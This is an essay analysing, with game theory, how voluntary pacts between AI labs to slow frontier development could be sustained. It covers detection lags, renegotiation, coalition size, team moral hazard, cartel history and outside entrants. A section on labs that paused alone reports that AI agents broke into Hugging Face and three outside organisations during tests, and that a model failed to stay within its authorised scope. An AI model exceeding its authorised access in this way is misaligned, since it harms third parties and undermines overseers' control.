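If the labs' pact expires after twelve quarters, neither lab has any future cooperation to lose in the twelfth, so both race. Both know this in the eleventh quarter, so they have nothing to lose by racing then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so the pact doesn't prevent racing in any of them. An open-ended pact avoids this problem because there might always be another quarter. Drafters who want a review date should therefore have the pact continue unless the parties end it, rather than lapse unless they renew it. But if the pact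 is easy to end and everyone expects somebody to end it on the review date, the problem returns.

A decisive lead is harder to draft around. Suppose each quarter of racing alone gives a lab a chance $w$ of getting so far ahead that the other's response no longer matters, and the leader then keeps receiving 16 for as long as the game lasts. The threat of a response works only if the lead hasn't arrived first. The condition becomes

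$$\big[\,0.95\,(1-h)(1-w)\,\big]^L\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}.$$

With a four-quarter lag and a 5 percent chance per quarter that outside events end the race, the pact holds only if $w$ is at most 6.8 percent. A relational contract is therefore least able to restrain the labs that most expect advanced AI to give its first developer an unassailable position. Executives at those labs may also want a pact most, if they think losing the race would be a disaster.

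Each lab also has to guess how the other sees these odds. Halac (2012) studies relational contracts in which the parties lack full information about what the relationship is worth. In an AI race, the best evidence about $h$ and $w$ comes from unpublished results inside each company. One lab could sign in good faith in January, get a startling training result in March and find that it is no longer in its interest to keep the pact. The other lab would see no change until after the breach, once the detection lag had passed.

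### What the other lab learns, and when

The first of the seven predictions was that binding terms rest only on verifiable facts, but the condition $d^L\ge 1/2$ does not require proof to an outsider. As Baker and colleagues note, the parties can base a relational contract on outcomes that only they observe. The chip orders and hiring that proved nothing to a judge in the earlier example are enough if they convince the other lab.

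Without a court, a drafter who follows the prediction will put effort in the wrong place. An early warning that the other lab believes helps the pact more than a dossier that would satisfy a judge after two years of hearings. Evaluators and logs still help, but mainly by helping the other signatories become sure sooner. Proof that would convince an outsider matters more when the pact has many members, because a lab that saw no violation needs a reason to believe the accuser.

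Incentives to cheat depend on whether discovery is random or comes after a fixed lag, as well as on the average delay. Suppose a cheater faces a chance $q$ of discovery in every quarter. Pacing is then worthwhile if $d\ge 1/(1+q)$. If $q$ is one quarter, discovery takes four quarters on average, and the discount factor has to be at least 0.80. With a fixed lag of four quarters, it has to be at least 0.84. Surprise checks therefore work somewhat better than a yearly audit with the same average delay, because an early discovery reduces the cheater's gain by more than a late one increases it. With surprise checks, pacing remains worthwhile up to about a 16 percent chance each quarter that the race ends, compared with 11.5 percent under the yearly audit.

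The response has a weakness that we would expect from the fourth prediction. Once a lab has cheated, both labs would rather go back to pacing at 10 than race at 4. Baker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, on one view, the parties would agree to start afresh after a breach, which would undermine the threat that kept them honest. They leave the dispute open.

In the two-lab example, the threat is easy to carry out, since a lab that expects the other to race does better by racing too. The punishment also needn't be permanent. With $d$ at 0.95 and a lag of four quarters, six quarters of mutual racing before a fresh start are enough to make the breach a loss, while five fall just short. A pact could therefore promise readmission after a fixed period, which is more believable than permanent hostility and leaves room for accidental breaches. But the pact would fail if labs habitually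 forgave cheaters at once.

### Can reports replace proof?

The fifth prediction suggests another way to deal with the lack of proof. If both labs know who raced, a procedure might get them to say so. Maskin and Tirole (1999) give the best-known version in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argue that parties who can't describe future events can still write a contract about the payoffs those events will bring, and fill in the physical details later. The difficulty is getting them to do so truthfully.

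In the simplest form of their mechanism, one party reports which actions are possible and what each would be worth to both sides. The other party can accept the report, which then determines the contract's outcome, or challenge it. If there is a challenge, the first party pays the challenger a large fine $P$. If the dispute is about what an action is worth to the first party, the challenger then offers that party a choice between the action and a sum of money. The sum is close to the reported value, so the first party's choice can expose a false report. If the choice doesn't contradict the report, the challenger pays $2P$ to an outsider.

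A pact could use the same idea. Suppose lab A reports that it has trained no model above the agreed size, and lab B challenges the report. A is then offered a payment of 3 in return for a year's ban on releasing any such model. If A told the truth, the ban costs it perhaps 1 in lost flexibility, so it accepts. If it has a secret model that would earn 8 within the year, it refuses. An arbitrator could infer from A's choice whether the report was true, without seeing a training log.

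The mechanism can only bring out facts that still affect what somebody wants. Maskin and Tirole illustrate this with a product whose colour would show whether the worker had made an effort but wouldn't affect how anyone used it. If the parties couldn't foresee the colours when they wrote the contract, no later procedure will extract that information. Similarly, suppose a lab skipped a safety test and was lucky. If the omission left it with no better model and no worse prospects, it will now make the same choices as a lab that ran the test, so the mechanism can't reveal the omission.

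False challenges are also a concern. Even an honest party loses $P$ when the other challenges it, and the mechanism relies on the challenger's own net loss of $P$ to deter false challenges. A wealthy lab might accept that loss to make a poorer competitor lose the same amount.

A pact without a court has a more basic problem than these design difficulties, because somebody else has to collect $P$, pass on the challenger's money and enforce the release ban. Maskin and Tirole's mechanism also requires a court that can check whether a proposed action is feasible. If no body can enforce payment, a lab that loses the challenge can refuse to pay.

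A fined lab might pay voluntarily to stay in the pact, but only up to what membership is worth. If refusal ended the pact at once, the lab would lose 6 in every later quarter, which is worth $6d/(1-d)$ today. That is 114 when $d$ is 0.95, about 32 when $d$ is 0.84, and only 6 when $d$ is 0.50. Such a fine, like the threat to race, depends on how much labs value later quarters, so it can't save a pact whose members expect the race to end soon. But it does punish one lab without making both race.

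Renegotiation threatens the mechanism even where an enforcer exists, because two labs about to lose $2P$ to an outsider would rather keep the money and split it. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the parties register the contract publicly and carry out the procedure before an arbitrator, or add a clause that rewards whichever party reveals a side deal. They also show that, if the parties dislike risk, a fine of random size can deter false challenges without any money leaving the pair. All of these remedies require an authority that can enforce payment, and Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is common in practice.

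The design would be easier with three or more labs. Each could report on the others, and no single liar could outweigh two truthful reports. The fine could go to a third lab instead of an outsider, so the members as a group would have less to gain by cancelling it. But even if every other member agrees that A raced, someone still has to collect the fine from A. The fifth prediction therefore fails for a pact that has only witnesses, though it could apply to one with an arbitrator who already holds the members' deposits.

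### When better enforcement weakens a pact

Baker and colleagues show why adding some formal enforcement can do harm, even when the problem is a missing enforcer. In their model, the firm can supplement its informal promises with an enforceable contract based on an imperfect measure, such as the number of units a worker produces. The better that measure becomes, the less the firm fears losing the worker's trust, because it can fall back on the enforceable contract. Once the measure is good enough, the firm would break any informal promise, so the worker believes none. The abstract of the published version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), adds that this can happen even to informal contracts that would otherwise achieve the ideal result.

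The same thing can happen to the two labs. Let $d$ be 0.9 and the lag four quarters, so that $d^L$ is about 0.66 and the pact holds. Suppose a government then announces that if the pact ever collapses, it will impose testing rules that leave each lab with 7 a quarter instead of 4. Under the general condition, $d^L$ must now be at least $(16-10)/(16-7)$, or about 0.67. It falls just short, so the pact fails, and after the breach both labs get 7 a quarter instead of 10. Without a pact, the same rules would have raised each lab's payoff from 4 to 7.

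Other legal support has the opposite effect. If an authority fines a lab an average of 3 for every quarter in which it races, the payoff falls to 13 for racing alone and 1 for mutual racing, and the required value of $d^L$ drops from 0.50 to 0.25. Legal support helps the pact when it makes a breach less profitable and weakens it when it makes life after a breach more comfortable. A politician's threat to regulate if the companies can't govern themselves may have either effect. It supports the pact if the companies would find regulation worse than racing, and weakens it if regulation would solve the problem that led them to form a pact.

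Baker and colleagues also find that formal and informal incentives can reinforce each other. If the formal contract is too poor to sustain the relationship by itself, improving it makes the relationship more valuable without giving the firm a better fallback. A testing service open only to the pact's members would work this way. If it were worth 1 a quarter to each lab, and a cheater kept access until the others found out, the required value of $d^L$ would fall from 0.50 to 0.46.

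In *The Limits of Leviathan*, Scott and Stephan (2006) extend this argument to relations between states, which also lack a dependable court. They hold that cooperation among the parties enforces much of international law, through repeat dealings, reputation and a preference for reciprocity. Repeat dealings and reputation give parties a reason to cooperate now for the sake of future gains. A preference for reciprocity is a willingness to return good treatment for good and bad for bad even against one's own interest, so it might keep some people cooperating in a last quarter, when they would gain more by stopping.

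*The Limits of Leviathan* separates formal from informal enforcement by how independent and powerful the enforcer is. It treats the European Court of Justice as a clear case of formal enforcement. The court's judges serve six-year terms, individuals as well as governments can bring cases, and its money judgments take effect in national law. A panel that governments set up for a single dispute is much less independent. By this test, a standards body that AI companies founded, funded and could leave would be closer to informal enforcement, however many rules it published.

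*Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* (Scott and Stephan) argues, more controversially, that coercive enforcement competes with self-enforcement in many cases, and that the best design limits coercion to protect self-enforcement. Scott and Stephan think domestic courts are generally right not to enforce an international agreement unless its framers clearly signalled that they wanted them to. That is a reason for a safety pact to state which of its promises courts are meant to enforce.

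The claim calls for some caution. Scott and Stephan say in *The Choice between Formal and Informal Enforcement* (2006) that most, if not all, current practice in enforcing international law fits their model. But they also hold that the best mix varies with an agreement's goals and context, and a theory that flexible can fit many different practices. Their evidence for crowding out comes partly from studies of individual contracting, and they acknowledge obvious differences between individuals' decisions and states' decisions.

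Koremenos (2014) argues that states may leave penalties out of an agreement by design. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has no punishment provisions, whereas the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s set them out in great detail. A lack of written penalties doesn't necessarily make a pact unenforceable, because its members may intend to punish breaches informally. This argument is weaker for the White House Accord, whose members' duties don't depend on one another.

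States also have more time. Most governments expect their neighbours to be there in thirty years, which keeps the discount factor high and allows slow informal enforcement to work. That enforcement is less likely to work among AI developers who think the race will be settled in a few years, even if they copy a treaty's wording.

### What courts can still do

Ordinary law still applies to a pact that has no court of its own. A judge is unlikely to order a lab to pace its development because it promised a competitor it would, and competition law may make some such promises void. But a judge can enforce several related duties, and the most useful ones make it possible to detect a breach sooner.

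Some of these duties come from statutes. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to a state office. It also bars materially false statements about their compliance with the framework, subject to a good-faith exception. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a value of $F$ too small to deter much at a company with billions in revenue. The reporting duty could matter more, but competitors don't receive the reports, and it covers incidents rather than decisions to train faster.

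Laws against deception apply more broadly. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices in the United States. A first violation usually leads to an order rather than a fine, but breaking the order can bring civil penalties. Securities law prohibits materially misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including privately held shares. A lab that told customers or investors it was pacing while it secretly raced could face action under either law.

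Neither law would make the lab pace. It could announce that it had changed its mind and lawfully start racing the same day. But an announced breach has a much shorter lag than a secret one. If fear of a fraud case cut the lag from four quarters to one, the two-lab pact could survive a 47 percent chance per quarter that the race ends, up from 11.5 percent. Courts would enforce only honesty, and the pact would rely on the other lab's response to deter racing.

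Courts tend to treat a statement such as "we are committed to responsible development" as too vague to mislead anyone, and an investor who sues for securities fraud generally has to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A pact can help by requiring each member to publish a specific, dated statement every quarter, such as "we trained no model above this amount of compute between January and March". If a lab stops publishing, the other members also get a warning.

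Contracts with auditors are a third route. A lab's agreement with an outside auditor is an ordinary commercial contract, and a court can enforce its terms on access, fees and reporting. The contract could require the auditor to tell every member of the pact about a breach within thirty days. The White House Accord has auditors but no such clause.

Incomplete-contract theory applies to the audit contract almost unchanged, including the problem of renegotiation. The lab and its evaluator can amend their agreement whenever both agree, and an evaluator that hopes to be hired again next year may consent to drop a clause the lab dislikes. The other labs can prevent this by becoming parties to the contract, so that any change needs their consent. They would then have a contract that a court could enforce, even though it still could not enforce the promise to pace.

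### Labs that paused alone

Everything so far assumes that a lab always gains by racing unless something deters it. Events in the summer of 2026 put that in doubt. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause followed a July security evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

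In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. No pact required either company to stop.

In the two-lab table, a lab acting alone always loses 6 by pacing. Suppose pausing also saves the lab $s$ in its own losses, such as those from another break-in, a lawsuit or the departure of worried customers. If $s$ is above 6, the lab does better by pausing, whatever its competitor does. The summer's incidents probably pushed $s$ above 6 for a while, at least for the activities the companies stopped. The table therefore describes quarters in which nothing has recently gone wrong.

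The pauses are weaker evidence for voluntary pacing in general. They were short and partial, and OpenAI began rolling out its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after restarting the delayed run. A company may stop a faulty process without intending to fall behind competitors. In September, OpenAI also shelved the next version's planned October release, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. That decision looks like a bigger sacrifice. However, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and much of the risk of going ahead again fell on OpenAI itself.

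A pact is needed for the remaining risks, which fall mostly on other people, and private losses can make it easier or harder to sustain. If pausing saves each lab 3 every quarter, mutual pacing is worth 13, the gain from cheating falls from 6 to 3, and the required value of $d^L$ drops from 0.50 to 0.25. But if serious incidents lead both labs to pause voluntarily in one quarter out of four, the pact adds nothing in those quarters, so its members have less to lose by breaking it. With a one-quarter lag, the discount factor they need then rises from 0.50 to 0.57.

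## Moving from two parties to many

With two labs, refusing to sign a pact has the same result as signing it and racing anyway, because either way no pact remains. But if four labs out of five agree to pace, the fifth can race openly without breaking any promise, and the four then have to decide whether pacing still makes sense. So a larger pact raises the question of who joins as well as whether members comply.

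Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that scholars of treaties had failed to study together whether states sign and whether they comply. Chayes and Chayes held that states keep treaties mainly because international law expects them to, and that treaty sanctions matter little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid agreements that would demand much of them. Barrett points out that the norm of compliance covers only treaties a state has signed, and no norm obliges it to sign. Similarly, a lab that breaks a published promise to pace its development is expected to explain why, whereas a lab that never signed can say it never agreed to the terms.

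### Who joins

Suppose the industry has five labs with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 4, plus 12 for every lab that paces, minus 18 if it paces itself. If $k$ labs pace,

$$\text{a pacing lab gets } 12k-14,\qquad \text{a racing lab gets } 12k+4.$$

A lab still gains 6 more by racing than by pacing, whatever the others do. But pacing by all five labs is now worth 46 to each, because each benefits from the restraint of four others.

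*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements that no third party can enforce. Its approach leads to the idea of a stable coalition, a group of signatories that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. To isolate the question of joining, we assume for now that signatories always keep their word. They decide together whether to pace, based on what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. When a signatory paces, it gives up 18 and brings 12 to every signatory, including itself. A lone signatory would therefore race, but two or more would pace.

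| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 28 |
| 3 | 22 | 40 |
| 4 | 34 | 52 |
| 5 | 46 | – |

If one lab leaves a two-lab coalition, the other gives up pacing and the leaver's payoff falls from 10 to 4, so neither leaves. A third lab would get 22 by joining but gets 28 outside, so it stays out. In a coalition of three, any member can raise its payoff from 22 to 28 by leaving, because the remaining two will keep pacing. Members of a coalition of four or five also gain by leaving. The only stable coalition therefore has two labs, which get 10 each, while the other three get 28 each.

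The two signatories are exactly as well off as they would be if the other three labs didn't exist. The model also doesn't determine which two labs will sign. Every lab would rather be outside a two-lab pact than in it, so they could all wait a long time for another lab to sign first.

If the benefit from each pacing lab falls from 12 to 7, the stable coalition grows to three labs, even though pacing is less valuable. Two signatories would now gain only 14 for every 18 they give up, so a pair no longer paces. Three signatories gain 21 and do pace. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop pacing and the leaver's payoff falls from 7 to 4, so each has a reason to stay.

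A signatory stays in the pact because it knows the others would stop pacing if it left. They would do so only in the smallest group for which pacing is worthwhile, and that group has to be larger when each member contributes less. If each pacing lab contributes a benefit of $b$, the size of the stable coalition is $18/b$, rounded up to a whole number.

| Benefit per pacing lab | Labs that sign | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Each lab gets if all pace | Total gain over all racing | Largest possible gain |
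|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 10 | 28 | 46 | 84 | 210 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 25 | 21 | 51 | 85 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | – | 6 | 10 | 10 |

At a benefit of 4, every lab signs and the pact achieves all the gains it could, but these are only 2 per lab. Barrett finds the same inverse relationship between participation and gains more generally. Depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail among three countries or succeed among two hundred, but an agreement can sustain cooperation among two hundred only when the total gains are small.

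A long list of signatures is poor evidence that a safety pact is strong. The Paris text has many signatories but sets no limit on training, and it could quickly lose signatories if it set one.

The pessimism depends partly on how far ahead the labs look. In the original example, a member that leaves a coalition of four expects its payoff to rise from 34 to 40. But another member would then leave, only two would remain, and the first leaver would end up with 28. A lab that foresees this stays, so a coalition of four far-sighted labs can hold, although a fifth lab still does better outside it, with 52. The model also treats all labs as identical, and Barrett admits that countries are not. A lab that loses customers after every safety incident may want to pace even when an otherwise identical lab without those losses wouldn't.

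### A clause that requires everyone

Drafters can try to make every signature decisive with a minimum-participation clause, such as one that puts the pact into effect only if all five labs sign. A lab then gets 46 if it signs and 4 if it refuses, because a refusal means nobody paces. All five sign, even with the benefit at 12. The clause gives each lab the same reason to stay that members of the smallest worthwhile coalition already have.

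The problem arises when one lab refuses anyway. The other four can then drop the clause and sign a new pact among themselves, which would bring each of them 34 instead of 4. If the holdout expects them to do so, it refuses and collects 52. So the clause works only if the four can't easily rewrite it. Approval from a competition authority might help if it covered only a pact among all five, because the four would then need a new approval to go ahead alone. For treaties, Battaglini and Harstad suggest a different solution, in which hold-up over investment lets members credibly threaten a less useful agreement.

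Requiring all five labs to sign also gives each one a veto. One lab that thinks the risks are exaggerated can stop the other four, and a lab that privately wants the pact can pretend to be reluctant to win an exemption. If only four signatures are required, the pact can go ahead despite one refusal. When exactly four labs sign, the pact needs each of them, and each gets 34. The lab outside gets 52, so all five have a reason to hold out in the hope of being that lab.

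Another remedy is to give members something outsiders can't have. Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which restricts trade between parties and non-parties, with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which has no comparable way to deter free riding. In the five-lab example, an exclusive benefit worth more than 6 a quarter would make every lab want to join. A shared testing service or early warnings about security flaws might be worth that much.

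However, benefits of this kind often depend on how many others have joined. Suppose each member gains 2 from every fellow member. A lab that joins four others gains 8, which outweighs the 6 it gives up by pacing, but a lab that joins two others gains only 4 and so stays out. The pact can then settle at five members or remain stuck at two. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly concludes that linking trade to the supply of a global public good at best turns the problem into one of coordination. That is an improvement, because a lab that expects everyone else to join then wants to join too, but somebody still has to persuade the labs that the others will join.

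### Whether members comply

Now suppose that all five labs have signed, and drop the assumption that they keep their word. Each will race permanently once it finds that any member has raced. A lab gets 46 by complying, 52 by racing while the other four pace, and 4 once the pact has collapsed. The self-enforcement condition from the two-lab case becomes

$$d^L\ \ge\ \frac{52-46}{52-4}=0.125,$$

compared with 0.5 for two labs. With a four-quarter detection lag, the pact would survive a chance of about 37 percent per quarter that the race ends, up from 11.5 percent. A larger pact seems easier to keep, because its members have more to lose and gain no more by cheating.

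This result relies on a threat the labs probably wouldn't carry out, which is to let the pact collapse if one of them defects. After a defection, the other four each get 34 a quarter if they keep pacing without the defector and 4 if they let the pact collapse, so punishing it would mean giving up 30 each. A defector that expects them to keep pacing can expect 52 a quarter for as long as they do.

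The next lab then faces the same temptation, since it can raise its payoff from 34 to 40 by racing. A third can go from 22 to 28. The defections stop when two labs remain in the pact, because either one's departure really would make the other give up. Compliance therefore breaks down at the same point as joining did. Barrett shows that the two limits coincide whenever what a member gives up by taking part doesn't depend on how many others take part, as here. A member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving, so a pact that deters departures also deters breaches. A strong norm of keeping promises would then add no members.

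### Punishments that the punishers want

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask which threats remain credible when players can talk after a breach. They doubt that players who know they can cooperate would stop forever because one of them cheated once. They call an arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation it can lead to is worse for every player than another situation it can lead to. The two labs' threat of permanent racing fails this test because both would rather resume pacing.

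But they also find a punishment that passes in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the type of game the two labs are playing. The cheater has to cooperate for a while as the other player defects. In the two-lab example, the cheater paces alone and gets −2, while the wronged lab races and gets 16. The wronged lab has no reason to end the punishment early, because it would get only 10 if both labs went back to pacing.

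The arithmetic for the cheater is simple. Racing brings it 6 more per quarter for the $L$ quarters before discovery. If it then has to pace alone for the same number of quarters, it loses 12 in each, since it gets −2 instead of 10. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$12\,d^L\ge 6,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d^L\ge\frac{1}{2}.$$

This is the same condition as under permanent racing. It is also enough for a cheater to accept its penance, because a cheater that refuses gains another 6 a quarter until the other lab finds out, and must then start the penance again. A pact between two labs can therefore replace a doubtful threat with a believable one without losing anything.

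The prisoner's dilemma is unusual in this respect. When Farrell and Maskin apply their test to two firms competing on price, the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each receives nearly a third of it or more. In a modified game of stone, paper, scissors, no cooperation survives the test. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, later found a faulty step in the proof of the general conditions and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The two-lab penance doesn't depend on that proof, because the arithmetic above checks it directly.

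With five labs, the punishers do better by forgiving the cheater than by imposing the same penance. If the cheater paces alone while the other four race, each of the four gets 16, compared with 46 if they forgive it. Even with three labs, each punisher would get 16 by punishing and 22 by forgiving. The limit is again two labs at a benefit of 12, and it rises to three at a benefit of 7.

A milder punishment avoids this problem in theory. After a breach, the pact could allow one of the innocent labs to race for a while and require everyone else, including the cheater, to keep pacing. The chosen lab gets 52 a quarter, so it won't agree to end the punishment early. The cheater's payoff falls by 12 a quarter, from 46 to 34, which deters it under the same condition as before. But the other three innocent labs also drop to 34. Together they lose 36 a quarter, while the chosen lab gains only 6. If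 they can pay it to stop racing, they will, and the cheater escapes punishment. Farrell and Maskin had similar doubts about their own test. They say that their results extend easily to more players, but they aren't convinced that the test is appropriate there, because a smaller group might renegotiate by itself.

Other theorists are more hopeful. *How to cooperate in the emissions game and other repeated public good games* proposes a strategy called LinC, which responds to a shortfall in proportion to its size and soon restores full cooperation. It proves that, under certain conditions, no player or group gains by deviating from the strategy and nobody can persuade the others to abandon it through renegotiation. A pact could also respond in proportion to a breach if labs can pace to different degrees. A lab that trained too large a model might accept a tighter limit the following year while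 the others took a looser one, keeping total restraint the same. In the five-lab example, a lab either paces or races, so a cheater cannot make up for its breach by pacing harder.

The fourth prediction, that threats of waste do not bind, therefore still holds with many parties, and it constrains a large pact more than a small one. Two labs can choose a punishment that benefits the victim, but victims usually have to sacrifice more as a pact gains members, so a clause that dissolves the whole pact after any breach deserves little weight. A drafter should compare what each innocent member would receive during the punishment with what it would receive by overlooking the breach.

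Barrett warns against applying his theory to firms, partly because firms that cannot lawfully cooperate may be unable to negotiate openly. Labs that can't safely discuss a breach would find it harder to agree to forgive it, so the threat that a breach would end the pact could be more credible among labs than among governments. But labs would also find it harder to agree on a pact in the first place.

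### When nobody knows who cheated

All these punishments require the labs to know who raced, but sometimes they may see only the combined result. For example, total purchases of advanced chips might be higher than five pacing labs could need, or a dangerous technique might spread with no sign of where it began.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem among people who produce something together. Each bears the full cost of working harder and shares the benefit with the rest. If the team observes only its total output $x$, it can make pay depend on nothing else. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, writes the constraint on a team of $n$ members who divide all their proceeds as

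$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x)=x,$$

where $s_i(x)$ is the amount that member $i$ receives. For everyone to make the right effort, each would have to lose the full value of any shortfall it caused. But when output falls by 1, the members' shares fall by 1 in total, so they can't each fall by 1.

The five labs face a version of this. Suppose they pay money into a common pool and share it out again according to whether the total shows that somebody raced. To deter racing, each lab must end up at least 6 worse off when the total reveals a breach, so the five must lose at least 30 between them. But if all the money stays among the five, whatever some lose the others gain. Their combined loss is then zero, so no way of dividing the pool can deter all five.

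The solution is to let money leave the group. An outsider could collect 6 or more from every lab whenever the total shows a breach, even though four of the five may be innocent. Holmstrom sees a new role for an owner in running incentive schemes that don't balance the budget, and suggests that this gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships. A standards body that was owned by the labs and returned all fines to them would have the same disadvantage as a partnership.

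An outside collector creates two problems. The labs would want to cancel a payment of 30 that benefits none of them, and the collector profits when somebody cheats. With a fine of 6, the collector could secretly pay one lab just 1 to race. That lab's gain of 6 from racing would cover its fine, leaving it 1 better off, and the collector would keep 29. The money should therefore go to somebody who cannot influence the labs' behaviour, such as a public research fund with no role in the pact.

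*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen 1987) offers a partial solution when team members are risk-averse. Under what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, all members but one are penalized when output is low. The five labs could do this by lottery, with four of them paying after a suspected breach and the fifth receiving everything. The average loss is zero, but the risk of a large payment may still deter a risk-averse lab. Workers who live on one salary probably fear such a lottery more than companies with diversified shareholders do.

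These difficulties disappear when the labs can tell which of them raced. That lab can pay its fine to the other four, so no money has to leave the group. This is a good reason to spend money on tracing breaches to particular labs rather than on measuring the industry's total more precisely.

### How long cartels last

Price-fixing cartels are probably the closest historical example of many rivals restraining themselves without a court to enforce their agreement. Each member agrees to sell less or charge more, and each could profit by cheating. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a wide range of studies of how cartels fared.

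Average cartel duration ranges from 3.7 to 10 years across the samples compared. Many cartels break up within a year, others last between five and ten years, and a few last for decades. One attempt to raise the price of aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990 because a major producer refused to cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

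International cartels between the world wars resemble safety pacts most closely. Their members generally believed their contracts were legal but unenforceable. They could talk openly, gather information and set penalties, but no outsider would enforce those penalties. In Suslow's sample from 1920 to 1939, the 28 episodes that ended before the Second World War could interrupt them lasted 3.7 years on average. Including the interrupted episodes raises the average to 8.3 years. The first average excludes many of the durable cartels, and the second doesn't measure how long the interrupted ones would have lasted without the war.

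Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels fail most often because of entry by new competitors and bargaining problems. Cheating, which economists since George Stigler have tended to expect to destroy cartels, is sometimes the cause. Members have to renegotiate their shares when demand or costs change, and disputes over those shares cause some price wars. Bargaining can become easier as a cartel gains experience, but entry becomes more likely the longer high prices last. Lasting cartels rely on regular reports or joint sales agencies to catch cheating early, and often separate the executives who set policy from the managers who monitor it. Those with many members almost always work through an industry association.

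*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), by the same two economists, analyses cartel break-ups statistically. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand varied were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to, and according to the abstract, "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". Retaliation may be a symptom of instability, since a cartel already in trouble has more to retaliate against. But the finding fits the five-lab example, in which punishment does serious harm to innocent labs. Changes in individual firms' discount rates also affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates didn't. This suggests watching for members of a safety pact that run short of money, because they may suddenly care much less about the future.

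Both sets of findings suggest that drafters of safety pacts worry too much about penalties and too little about outsiders and how to change the terms. A limit on training compute that looks fair in January may favour whichever lab finds a more efficient method in June. A pact needs an agreed way to adjust the limit, or its members will have to renegotiate the whole pact.

The comparison with cartels is limited, partly because a cartel divides a profit, whereas the members of a safety pact all enjoy the same safety. In the standard cartel model that Levenstein and Suslow summarise, each of $n$ firms receives $1/n$ of the monopoly profit, and a cheat can take all of it for one period. Colluding is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least $1-1/n$, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. In the pacing example with a one-quarter lag, the required discount factor falls from 0.5 to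 0.125 if the labs believe the threat of collapse. The evidence that concentration helps cartels therefore bears more on the difficulty of coordinating many firms than on a lab's temptation to cheat.

Many cartels also break down and form again, and a firm that cheats usually gains some months of extra sales. A lab that cheats might gain a lead that nobody can reverse. If so, a pact could last five years, the average for a cartel, and still fail at the only moment that mattered. And cartel members can count shipments and compare prices, which are much easier to observe than a training run inside a competitor's data centre.

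The records are a biased sample. Prosecutors chose many of the cases, partly by offering leniency to members who confessed, and undetected cartels may have been different. A cartel can also exist on paper without raising prices. A British survey found that firms in some industries carried out their agreements only in part or not at all. Similarly, a safety pact could stay in force for ten years without slowing any developer down.

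### Labs outside the pact

Entry threatens a safety pact much as it threatens a cartel, because the members' restraint creates an opening for everyone else. In the five-lab example, an outsider only free-rides on the safety that the signatories provide while it keeps racing, but a real outsider can also catch up with them.

Suppose an outsider is two quarters behind the signatories, and they slow to half the outsider's speed. The outsider gains half a quarter's progress on them every quarter, so it catches up after four quarters. If the signatories stop completely, it catches up after two. In general, an outsider $g$ quarters behind catches up after $g/(1-s)$ quarters, where $s$ is the signatories' speed as a fraction of the outsider's.

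If the signatories expect to abandon the pact when the outsider arrives, the pact has an end date. If they know the date in advance, the pact unravels as it did for the two labs. If the date is uncertain, the outsider's possible arrival raises the chance that the race ends in any given quarter. The limits for two labs then show roughly how far away the outsider has to be for the pact to hold.

| Detection lag | Highest tolerable chance of arrival per quarter | Corresponding average wait |
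|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 47% | about 2 quarters |
| 2 quarters | 26% | about 4 quarters |
| 4 quarters | 11.5% | about 9 quarters |
| 8 quarters | 3.5% | about 29 quarters |

Two labs can sustain a pact with a shorter lead over outsiders if they detect each other's breaches faster. If they would discover a breach within three months, the pact can hold even when they expect an outsider to catch up in about half a year. If discovery takes a year, the outsider must be more than two years away on average.

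The members' lead over outsiders may change once the pact begins. Outsiders that mostly copy published methods or train on the outputs of frontier models will slow down when the leaders do, but those with strong research of their own won't. A lag measured before the pact could therefore be shorter or longer than the time outsiders would take to catch up under it. The lag also varies by ability, since a developer can be close behind in programming but further behind in the biological skills that a pact might be meant to limit.

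Open-weight developers can't take back a model once they have released it, and one release can shorten the lag of many outsiders at once, including some that had no frontier programme before. Even if the developer later joins the pact, its signature doesn't bind the people who have already downloaded the model.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm the pact is meant to prevent. The example assumes that every pacing lab adds 12 to everyone's safety, whatever the others do. That may be reasonable for dangers that come from the most advanced systems, where restraint by a few leaders can reduce the risk considerably until others catch up, but not for a danger that any one careless developer can cause, such as by releasing a model that helps people make a weapon.

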